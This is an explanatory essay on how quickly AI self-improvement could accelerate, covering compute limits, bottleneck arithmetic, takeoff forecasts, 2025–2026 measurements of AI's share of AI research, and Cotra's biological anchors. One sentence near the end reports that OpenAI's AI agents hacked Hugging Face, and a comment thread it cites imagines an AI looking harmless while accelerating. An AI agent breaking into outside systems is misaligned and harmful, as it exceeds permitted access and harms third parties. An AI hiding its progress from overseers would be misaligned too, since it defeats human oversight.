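Hardware limits what could happen in a takeoff lasting a few hours. If a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, somewhat larger than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, lasts 90 days, the same machines perform about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in five hours, or 1/432 of the run. That is about half of what Google used to train PaLM in 2022.

To train a full successor in five hours on those machines, the AI would first have to make training 432 times as efficient. Training efficiency now improves about threefold a year, and at that rate this would take five and a half years. The successor would also have to learn from far fewer updates. At Llama's pace of one update every seven seconds, five hours allow about 2,600, whereas Llama had more than a million.

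So improvement within hours has to come from changes that need no full retraining. Eth and Davidson list several. The AI could rewrite its scaffolding, for example by giving itself better tools or a better way to divide a task among copies. It could also improve its prompts, fine-tune itself by training the existing network a little further on selected examples or rewards, or find new ways to modify parts of the network directly. Faster code for running the model also counts, because it allows more copies to run on the same chips.

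Some of these changes can be made within hours. Changing a prompt takes seconds, and reinforcement learning can bring large gains in a few hundred updates when the model can already almost do the task. But we lack evidence that such gains keep adding up over repeated rounds while most of the network stays the same. Better tools, for example, help only as far as the model can use them. Eth and Davidson accept that methods without long training runs may all fail to sustain progress.

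Eth and Davidson also consider a more radical workaround, in which AI researchers give up machine learning and design intelligent programs explicitly, as many people tried to do before the 2000s. For decades, however, simple methods with more computation have outperformed clever design. Eth and Davidson reply that this happened while computing power grew much faster than the number of researchers. If the number of chips stayed fixed and the number of AI researchers exploded, careful design might become worthwhile again. This is possible, but an approach with a poor record would have to succeed very quickly once conditions changed.

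AlphaZero could overtake Stockfish in four hours partly because the rules of chess let it score each finished game exactly, almost instantly and with almost no computation. Testing whether a new training method makes a better AI researcher takes longer, because someone has to train a model with it and then see what research the model can do.

### The part of the work that stays slow

Suppose a year of AI research consists of nine tenths thinking and programming, which AI can speed up, and one tenth waiting for experiments, which it can't. If AI does the first part s times as fast, the whole takes

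0.1 + 0.9/s years.

With s at 10, the year shrinks to 69 days, and with s at 100, to 40. Even if the thinking took no time, 36.5 days would remain. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computers in 1967. The year could shrink to five hours only if the slow part took no more than five hours, or about 0.06 percent of the year.

The usual reply is that the slow tenth is not fixed. People design today's experiments to suit human researchers, who are expensive and make mistakes. AI researchers could find errors before a run starts, choose the most informative experiments, and stop each one as soon as the result is clear. They could also rely more on small trial models, like those Meta used to plan Llama. Each gain in efficiency also means the next experiment needs less computing power. If better algorithms let a laptop train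 a model the size of GPT-3, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size.

Eth and Davidson, who make this reply, also give two reasons to doubt it. As the best models improve, small experiments may stop being informative, so larger ones would be needed. Past progress may also have depended on growing hardware, with each new scale of computing bringing its own set of easy discoveries. If so, an AI limited to a fixed number of chips would soon run out of easy discoveries. Both are hard to test now because computing power and algorithms have improved together for as long as anyone has measured them.

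*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. Only the software loop could possibly run within hours, because a new chip takes months to manufacture and a new factory takes years to build.

The arithmetic of bottlenecks does not rule out much faster progress. An AI that needs five weeks for what used to take a year is moving about ten times as fast, which would be an extraordinary change, but the work would still take weeks rather than hours.

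### Whether self-improvement would begin suddenly

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* and later writing, Christiano objects that AI will be mediocre at improving AI, then fairly good at it, before it is very good at it. He argues that AI takes over its own improvement when it starts to contribute more than people do, and that at that moment it only matches the human pace, so progress does not explode then.

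Suppose the contribution of AI to AI research grows tenfold every year. A year before AI catches up with people, it adds 10 percent to the speed of research. When it catches up, research runs at twice the old speed, so a year's work takes six months. A year later, research runs at eleven times the old speed. It would take more than three years after AI caught up for a year's work to fit into five hours. The tenfold rate is an assumption, and feedback could make the growth speed up. But the first stage would still last months or years, during which anyone involved could see AI research accelerating.

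Christiano expected to see it in the wider economy too. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff by this definition would be far faster than any economic growth on record, so his dispute with Yudkowsky is about how much warning there would be.

Yudkowsky's answer is that some abilities matter only above a threshold. DeepMind's first AlphaFold program, which predicts the shapes of proteins, foreshadowed the second, but only the second was accurate enough to start replacing other methods. In *Hard Takeoff* he placed the threshold for self-improvement at the ability to understand AI theory. He argued that an AI that can only tidy up its own code would soon run out of improvements, while one that could rewrite an AI textbook could keep finding new ideas. As light evidence, he also mentioned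 how far humans have outstripped chimpanzees despite having similar brains.

The uranium pile shows what each side gets right. Each neutron causes, on average, k further neutrons. Below k = 1 the reaction always dies out, and above it the reaction grows by itself, so one more brick can make a dramatic difference, as Yudkowsky says. But even below the threshold, one neutron from outside leads to an average total of 1/(1 − k) neutrons, which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. If AI research works like this, each human idea would lead to more and more follow-up improvements as the threshold approached, and researchers would notice. They would get no warning only if k jumped from well below 1 to above it in a single step, for instance through one large discovery.

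Developers reported partial speed-ups from AI in 2025 and 2026, while people still set the direction of the research. This fits Christiano's account of the period before AI can do the research without people. It is much weaker evidence about what happens after that, because none of those systems had reached that point.

Even a slow start may leave little time to react. Readers commenting on *What I Think, If Not Why*, another post from the 2008 debate, discussed a takeoff that lasts two years. One argued that if the AI became visible after a year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Others answered that a project could keep its work secret for two years, or that an AI on an accelerating curve would look harmless for most of that time. In the halving series, the last eight of the AI's twelve cycles take place in the final six and a half weeks.

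### What forecasters estimated in 2025 and 2026

Few detailed forecasts now depend on an AI improving itself within hours. Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superhuman AI would be catastrophic, but the argument doesn't require a takeoff that short. People now mention hours mostly as a possibility that nobody can rule out, or as the length of a single cycle of self-improvement near the end of a takeoff.

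AI Futures, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes less than a year to go from outperforming the best human programmers to vastly outperforming people at everything. A model the group released in December 2025 produces takeoffs lasting from under a year to many years, depending on the inputs.

Forethought researchers Eth and Davidson consider a world in which AI can do all the remote work of AI research and the amount of hardware stays constant. They estimate a 30 to 60 percent chance that software progress would then feed back on itself and accelerate enough to produce dramatically more advanced AI within months. Soon after full automation, AI software might double in efficiency or capability every few days or faster, compared with every few months today. This is the closest their estimates come to hours, and it is the time for a single doubling.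 If the feedback is too weak, they expect progress to continue at about today's pace for a year or so and then slow down.

They also calculated how much time training runs would add. If the first run after full automation takes two months and each later run takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, the runs take no more than 20 months in total, however many there are. If each takes 0.75 times as long, the limit is eight months. A separate model by Davidson, in which each system can build on the training of the last, suggests that the need for training would make the takeoff one to three times as long as it would otherwise be.

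Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will probably drive a century of progress in technology as a whole in less than ten years. It bases this on the growth of total research effort. The computation needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the number of AIs doing research grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 percent. According to the paper, progress is likely to be slower in fields that depend on long or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development.

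The most direct estimate of takeoff speed is *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which Davidson and Tom Houlden published in 2025. They assume that AI has fully automated AI research, that hardware stays constant, and that software has contributed about half of recent AI progress. Their model then needs three guesses:

- how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over, for which they use a range from 2 to 32 times the recent pace
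- how strongly each improvement helps or hinders the next, compared with the growing difficulty of finding new ones
- how far software can improve before it reaches its limits

They drew these values at random many times and estimate a probability of about 60 percent that the takeoff produces more than three years of AI progress in less than one year. The probability that it produces more than ten years of progress in that time is about 20 percent. By comparison, three years of progress in five hours would require research to run more than 5,000 times as fast as it does now.

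These probabilities depend on guesses. In the discussion of the paper, one of its authors agreed that the limits of software are far more uncertain than the model's range suggests. He had interviewed people about how much more efficient than the brain software could become, and he called the resulting figures especially speculative. He accepted that a wider range would put more probability on really dramatic takeoffs. A takeoff could then go further, but the time needed for experiments and training would still limit how fast it happened.

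## How much AI had sped up AI research by late 2026

The forecasts of a rapid takeoff begin with AI that can do all the work of AI research. No company had announced such an AI by early October 2026, but language models were already writing code, running experiments and tuning training programs at the companies that build them. It is hard to tell how much this sped up AI progress, because those companies were also buying more chips and hiring more researchers.

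### The pace from one model to the next

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into a single scale. It estimates how hard each test is as well as how capable each model is, so it can compare models that took different tests. The best score was 126 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142 in December 2024 (o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). It rose by about 9 points a year from GPT-4 to o1, and by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra.

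Epoch dates the change of pace to around April 2024. AI research assistants probably did not cause it, because Anthropic did not release Claude Code, its tool that lets a model write and run code by itself, until February 2025. A more likely cause is reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, which developers began using in 2024.

A point on the index has no meaning of its own, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, relate it to training computation. The score rises by about 6.5 points when computation grows by a factor of e, or 2.72, which makes 15 points for a tenfold increase. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware 2.5-fold, while algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these have the effect of about eleven times as much computation each year,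 so the index should rise by

6.5 × ln (1.5 × 2.5 × 3) ≈ 16 points a year.

About 9 of these points come from chips and spending and 7 from algorithms, so larger budgets and ordinary algorithmic progress could account for the whole recent trend. The inputs are too rough to expect such a close match, and AI may already have helped with the algorithms, but the trend alone is not evidence of a feedback loop.

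METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a different measure, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Anthropic cites time horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Anthropic says the time horizon now doubles roughly every four months, compared with every seven months previously.

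Time horizons depend heavily on which tasks METR includes. METR's January 2026 table gives Sonnet 3.7 only one hour, and a correction in March lowered the values of recent models by up to 20 percent. The tasks are mostly programming problems that a computer can score, which are tidier than most work. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours when METR tested it in spring 2026, so time horizons can't show whether progress sped up after that.

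Self-improvement would have to raise this pace from model to model, and a shorter training run wouldn't do so by itself. If a company uses twice as many chips to finish a three-month run in six weeks, it gets the same model, with a one-time gain of six weeks. The next model will be better only if researchers have found better methods or the company can afford more computation. Most of the computing power goes into the search for better methods. According to an Epoch estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024.

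### What AI contributed to the research

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. By Google's own figures, it sped up one operation used in training Gemini by 23 percent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent, or about 22 hours on a 90-day run. These figures imply that the operation took up about a twentieth of training time. Gemini was thus helping to train its successors, though this feedback loop was very weak.

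Anthropic has reported a far larger number for similar work. Each time it releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

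The figure of 52 describes how fast the improved code ran, not how fast research went. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, and Anthropic itself warns against reading the figure as a speed-up of real training. Large training runs leave much less room for improvement. Meta's chips worked at about 41 percent of their theoretical maximum during the Llama run, so perfect code for the same arithmetic would have made them only 2.4 times as fast. Speeding up code is only a small part of research, so the rest of the work limits the overall gain, as Amdahl's law describes.

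The comparison with people is more informative, although a working day is a short time to give a researcher. In July 2026, METR looked at larger budgets using NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that each further 1 percent of speed costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. An AI agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress had nearly stopped by the time its run had cost a few thousand dollars. The agent's result comes from a single run, so the amount at which progress stalls may vary.

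AI agents have also taken on whole research projects. In a test Anthropic published in April 2026, two human researchers and a group of Claude agents each tried to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its supervisor. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The two people closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The Claude agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

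Other results are less favourable. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra of four attempts at autonomous research. It found weaknesses in both judging ideas and carrying them out. Cunningham and colleagues also cite recent system cards, the reports companies publish about new models. In these, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but solved few complex debugging problems.

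The agents seem weakest at choosing what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had models suggest what to do instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time.

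Company-wide figures are harder to interpret. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and in March the median estimate among 130 research staff was that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic thinks both figures overstate the gain. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review of an Anthropic risk report, also cites research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed.

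In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes its scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. It led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July. One copy of Claude then studied how people and AI divided the work, and another assigned each task a level.

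Claude was therefore grading its own contribution, and the index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude collaborates on most of the remaining work, or smaller, because the tasks it leads still take time. The jump from under 1 percent may also exaggerate how much Claude improved, since a small improvement can move many tasks from "collaborates" to "leads" at once.

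OpenAI said in the same month that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", again by its own measurements. It defines this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

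### When feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues set out what it would take for AI's help with AI research to lead to self-sustaining acceleration. Their model uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent. If 1 percent more researchers make 0.5 percent more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5.

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, and let Ȧ be the amount by which A improves in a year. A higher A affects Ȧ in two ways. Directly, it can make the next improvement easier to find, or harder if researchers have already used up the easy ideas. Indirectly, it makes AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find the next improvement. The strength of the indirect effect is the product of its two steps. Progress then accelerates by itself if

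a + (c × d) > 1.

Here a is the direct elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A, c is the elasticity of AI capability with respect to A, and d is the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to capability.

To see why the threshold is one, suppose the total is 1.2. When A doubles, the yearly improvement is multiplied by 2^1.2, or about 2.3. That is more than A grew, so the percentage growth rate is 15 percent higher and the next doubling takes less time. If the total is 0.8, the yearly improvement grows only 1.74-fold, so the growth rate falls by 13 percent and each doubling takes longer than the last. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below one, so steady progress there has needed ever more researchers.

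Nobody can measure all these elasticities separately, so Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, AI labour and experiments into a single quantity, research effort. The condition then becomes a product of three terms:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, explain the return to research by considering what happens when the number of researchers doubles. If software eventually becomes twice as efficient, the return is 1, and if it becomes four times as efficient, the return is 2. Historically, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at ln 3/ln 3 = 1. For the effect of algorithms on capability, they use the earlier figure of 6.5 index points, assuming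 that better algorithms help as much as an equal increase in computation. The remaining term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra index point has to raise research effort by more than about 15 percent.

An algorithm that is 1 percent more efficient raises the index by 0.065 points. If each point adds 15 percent to research effort, 0.065 points add about 1 percent, which is just enough to produce another 1 percent gain in efficiency. If each point adds less than 15 percent, the gain shrinks with each round.

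### Fifteen percent needed, nine observed

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released together with Claude Code in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive at all. If staff have since become four times as productive, as they estimated in the survey, the average gain is

ln 4/16 ≈ 0.09,

or about 9 percent per point. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, they would have had to become nearly twelve times as productive. In terms of the uranium pile, each improvement would lead directly to 0.56 further improvements, so the reaction would strengthen what people do but not keep itself going.

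Both percentages are rough, and modest changes in the inputs move them a long way. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Needed per point | Observed per point |
|---|---|---|
| As Cunningham and colleagues calculate | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold | 18% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year instead of threefold | 23% | 9% |
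| Staff became twice as productive instead of four times | 15% | 4% |
| Human work makes up a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |

Only the tenfold estimate would put AI above the threshold. It comes from a February 2026 analysis by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which counts improvements at every stage of training. But it is hard to reconcile with the other numbers, which fit the threefold estimate much better. If algorithms improved tenfold a year while chips and spending grew as Genewein and colleagues estimate, an effect of 6.5 would make the index rise by about 24 points a year, well above the pace Epoch has measured.

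Two of the other changes seem likely to be real. Research effort has probably been growing faster, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Unless efficiency growth has sped up in proportion, the return to research has fallen and the threshold has risen. A fourfold gain in engineers' output also raises research effort by less than fourfold, because experiments need chips too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay accounted for about a third of the cost of developing models. If an input's share of the cost reflects its share of the effect, quadrupling human output raises research effort only about 1.6-fold.

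However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Suppose the first eight points made staff 1.3 times as productive and the last eight brought the total gain to fourfold. Each of the last eight would then have been worth about 14 percent, just under the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably increasing, because GPT-5 helped researchers far more than GPT-2 did. They therefore conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but leave open that it soon could.

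AI could also pass the threshold for a while and then fall back below it. If training has two stages that take equal amounts of computation and AI can improve only one of them, training can become at most twice as efficient, even if that stage ends up needing no computation. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts mainly where checking results takes few resources, as in making existing code run faster. Testing new network designs takes more. AI may also become much better at research on algorithms without improving as much at work that depends on hard-to-obtain data.

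A more capable model can also strengthen the feedback by earning more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to make the next model more capable. The calculation leaves this out because buying chips and building data centres takes longer than improving software. Including it would make acceleration easier to sustain until power or investment ran short.

### Whether AI progress has already accelerated

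Anthropic found in 2026 that its pace of progress had not doubled for any sustained period. The public index supports this. The best score rose by about 17 points in the thirteen months between GPT-5 and Astra. If algorithmic progress had been twice as fast throughout the past year, it would have added about 14 points instead of 7, and the best score would have risen by around 23. But a model released in September mostly reflects research done months earlier, and Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research in February. Any effect of the sharp rise in that share since then would show up mainly in later models.

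Opinions differ on how much recursive self-improvement is already happening. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it "is starting to happen across the industry". *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI has written of "early signs" of it in today's systems. But the technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, also published in September 2026, that progress on real research tasks has been flat, based on OpenAI's results.

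Part of the disagreement is about the term. Anthropic's June essay reserves it for full autonomy, but Amodei can't mean that, because Anthropic's own index found no fully autonomous research. He is right in the weaker sense that AI helps to build better AI, which AlphaEvolve had already shown in 2025. Naam is asking about the result of that help, and so far the public measurements support him better. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a report from the American think tank IFP, draws a similar distinction. It finds empirical support for rapid progress towards automated research, but says it is less well understood how much this will accelerate AI capabilities.

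The speed of AI progress alone may not show whether improvements in AI are amplifying each other. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a "reproduction number" as the ratio of how strongly each improvement feeds back into research to how quickly further improvements become harder to find. When this number is above one, improvements amplify each other from one generation of AI to the next. In the paper's basic model, more money or staff speeds up progress without changing the number, so AI can advance quickly without any self-amplification. The number can also rise above one while progress at first accelerates too slowly for anyone to notice.

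Burtsev also finds that the time needed to turn an improvement into a working successor limits the speed of amplification. With a reproduction number R and a delay of τ years, an extra gain can grow at a rate of at most ln R/τ a year. If R is 1.5 and a successor takes six months, the gain takes at least ten months to double, however many researchers or AI agents take part. Because companies copy one another's advances, the industry as a whole could pass the threshold even if every company remained below it.

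Better data would have to come from the companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control* points out that Anthropic's June essay doesn't separate AI's own contribution from gains due to more computing power, data and human research. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also suggest randomised trials in which similar staff work with models of different ability. These would measure the gain per index point without relying on staff's impressions of their own productivity.

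Calendar time has also become a less reliable guide to the speedup because companies sometimes slow down on purpose. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026 after its AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*), and it announced another pause in September.

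## The same comparison in computation and information instead of years

Evolution took four billion years, which is 200 million times as long as a person's first twenty years. Those twenty years are about 80 times as long as a 90-day training run. Ranking these three observed processes by computation instead of time changes their order, and ranking them by information changes it again.

### Years, cycles, FLOP and bits

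| Process | Time | Cycles | FLOP | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution to human brains | 4 billion years | About 100 million generations since the first brains | 10⁴¹ since the first neurons | At most 6 × 10⁹, the capacity of a human genome |
| A person to the age of twenty | 20 years | No agreed unit | 6 × 10²³ | 7 × 10⁸ remembered, judging by memory tests |
| Training Llama 3.1 405B | 89 days | 1.15 million updates | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | At most 1.5 × 10¹², the capacity of its parameters |
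| AI self-improvement | | | | |

The last row is empty because no AI is known to have designed and trained its own successor without human help.

Llama's training took about an eightieth as long as a childhood but used 60 times as much computation. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size in the five-hour example, would use about 800 times as much as a childhood. Evolution used far more computation than a childhood or either training run.

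Llama ranks first when measured in bits. Its 405 billion parameters can store about 3.6 bits each, or 1.5 × 10¹² bits in total. That is about 240 times the capacity of a human genome and 2,000 times what a twenty-year-old is estimated to remember by Landauer's method. Evolution ranks so much lower partly because selection acts only through the number of offspring each animal leaves, while backpropagation calculates a separate correction for every parameter at every update.

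The bits column is the least reliable because its entries measure different things. The figures for the genome and the network are upper limits on what they can hold, while the person's figure is an estimate of what she remembers. Her figure would be higher than Llama's if her synapses store as much as some anatomical estimates suggest. Worden's strict limit on selection, if correct, means that evolution has contributed only about ten million bits to the design of brains.

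### How Cotra reached 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹

Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation a human brain performs while it matures, and how much all animal brains performed during evolution. The estimates appear in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report on transformative AI (TAI) that she wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation.

Her estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP for a lifetime is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second times a billion seconds, or about 32 years, which she took as the time from birth to a person's most productive age. The rate is the most uncertain part of this calculation. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. If every signal counts as one operation, the brain performs between 10¹³ and 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, but nobody knows whether one operation per signal is the right count. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated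 10¹³ per second for the whole brain by scaling up from the retina, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had estimated 2 × 10¹⁶. Their rates would give 10²² and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a lifetime.

To estimate the computation in evolution, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the computation that all animals together perform per second. She dated the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, or 1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds, and rounded this to 10¹⁶.

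To estimate the computation per second, she had to decide what a typical animal was like over that period. She chose the nematode, a tiny worm. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² nematodes are alive at any time, and the best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so she assumed that each worm performs 10,000 FLOP per second:

10²¹ worms × 10⁴ FLOP per second = 10²⁵ FLOP per second.

Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ each come to 7 × 10²⁴, nearly as much as the worms. But people have been this numerous for only a moment of evolutionary time, while tiny animals have probably been abundant throughout. Cotra therefore treated the average ancestor as a nematode in a population of 10²¹, and obtained

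10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

This total covers only the last 15 percent of life's history and counts everything before the first neuron as zero, although cells were already responding to their surroundings. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had given a much wider range. He estimated that repeating the evolution of nervous systems within one year would take machines running at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, or 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP altogether. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about how detailed the model of each nerve cell has to be.

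Cotra's figures also rank evolution as the fastest process, rather than the slowest, when speed is measured in computation per second. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days averages about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, which is 60,000 times the rate she assumed for a brain. Her rate for evolution, 10²⁵ FLOP per second, is more than 150,000 times higher than that of the training run. At that rate, the world's animals perform as much computation in 50 seconds as the chips do in the whole run. The chips would need about 50 trillion years to reach 10⁴¹ FLOP, her estimate of evolution's total computation.

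### Six anchors for one forecast

Cotra wanted to forecast when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model. Many copies of such a model, working together, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, according to Epoch AI's summary of her report. She first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods. She then projected how fast computation would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and budgets would grow.

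The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, but not which biological quantity a developer would have to match. Cotra therefore used six such quantities, which she called anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median requirement, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation of one brain up to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
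| Neural network, short horizon | Brain's computation per second, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks to decades | 10³⁸ | 20% |
| Genome | Number of bytes in the human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | Computation of all animal brains | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

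The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that even 10⁴¹ FLOP would be too little. The "horizon" is how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change improved it. The horizon is longer for planning research than for writing sentences, because a bad plan may take months to fail, while a wrong word shows up at once.

The genome anchor shows how the information in one process can enter an estimate of computation for another. The human genome holds 750 million bytes, so suppose a model needs only 750 million parameters and one training example for each. Suppose also that an example covers five years of experience, or 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, and that the model performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience. The product is

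(7.5 × 10⁸) × (1.6 × 10⁸) × 10¹⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10³³ FLOP,

close to the median in the table. Cotra doubted this anchor because of what it implies for smaller brains. If it were right, anyone with about two million dollars in 2020 could have trained a mouse-sized network to pick up an unfamiliar video game in an hour, and nobody had managed that.

The lifetime anchor's median is 10,000 times the lifetime estimate. Cotra first raised the requirement from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, partly because existing networks needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred times as much text as a person could read in a lifetime, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, had played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Her other reasons were that machines tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts, and that babies start life with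 useful tendencies supplied by evolution. She then raised the requirement to 10²⁸ because companies could already afford the smaller amounts of computation, and if those had been enough, someone would probably have built a transformative model and made a fortune.

Cotra estimated a chance of about 8 percent that developers could afford a transformative model by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. In 2021, training a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take days to months of thought would have cost about a million trillion dollars, according to *Forecasting transformative AI* by Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy. Cotra's forecast therefore relied on costs falling enormously. Karnofsky called the evolution anchor "very conservative", because machine learning improves much faster than the trial and error of natural selection.

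### Objections to the evolution estimate

Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects criticisms of the 10⁴¹ figure. In one, the forecaster Nuño Sempere objects that the figure counts only what happens inside nervous systems. Neurons respond to light, smells, predators and other animals, so rerunning evolution on a computer would require simulating the surroundings too.

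How much computation this adds depends on how detailed the simulated surroundings have to be. Suppose the simulation uses 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second on them, which raises Cotra's total by 40 percent. The Earth's surface measures 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so every square ten metres across gets nearly 10¹² FLOP per second, roughly what a good graphics card delivers. That might be enough. But if each of the 10²¹ worms needed its own detailed world, at 10¹¹ FLOP per second, the total would rise ten-million-fold, to 10⁴⁸ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to settle the question but found it hard to make progress. A model that learns from text avoids almost all of this computation, because reading stored text takes hardly any.

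Another criticism is based on the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun, which Ahuja and Schmidt convert into FLOP. An earlier estimate by the researcher Ege Erdil used Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy a computer needs to erase one bit. Animals use far more energy than this minimum, so Ahuja and Schmidt used the efficiency of real bodies and brains instead. They obtained upper bounds of 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP from the body's efficiency and 6 × 10⁴⁰ from the brain's, both slightly below Cotra's figure. Ahuja and Schmidt describe their work as a draft.

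The available energy would allow a higher estimate. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule. At that efficiency, Cotra's 10²⁵ FLOP per second would take 200 gigawatts, and plants capture roughly 100,000 gigawatts from sunlight. So a bound near 10⁴⁰ depends on an assumption about how little of this energy reached nervous systems. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of a million anyway, so a factor of five hardly matters.

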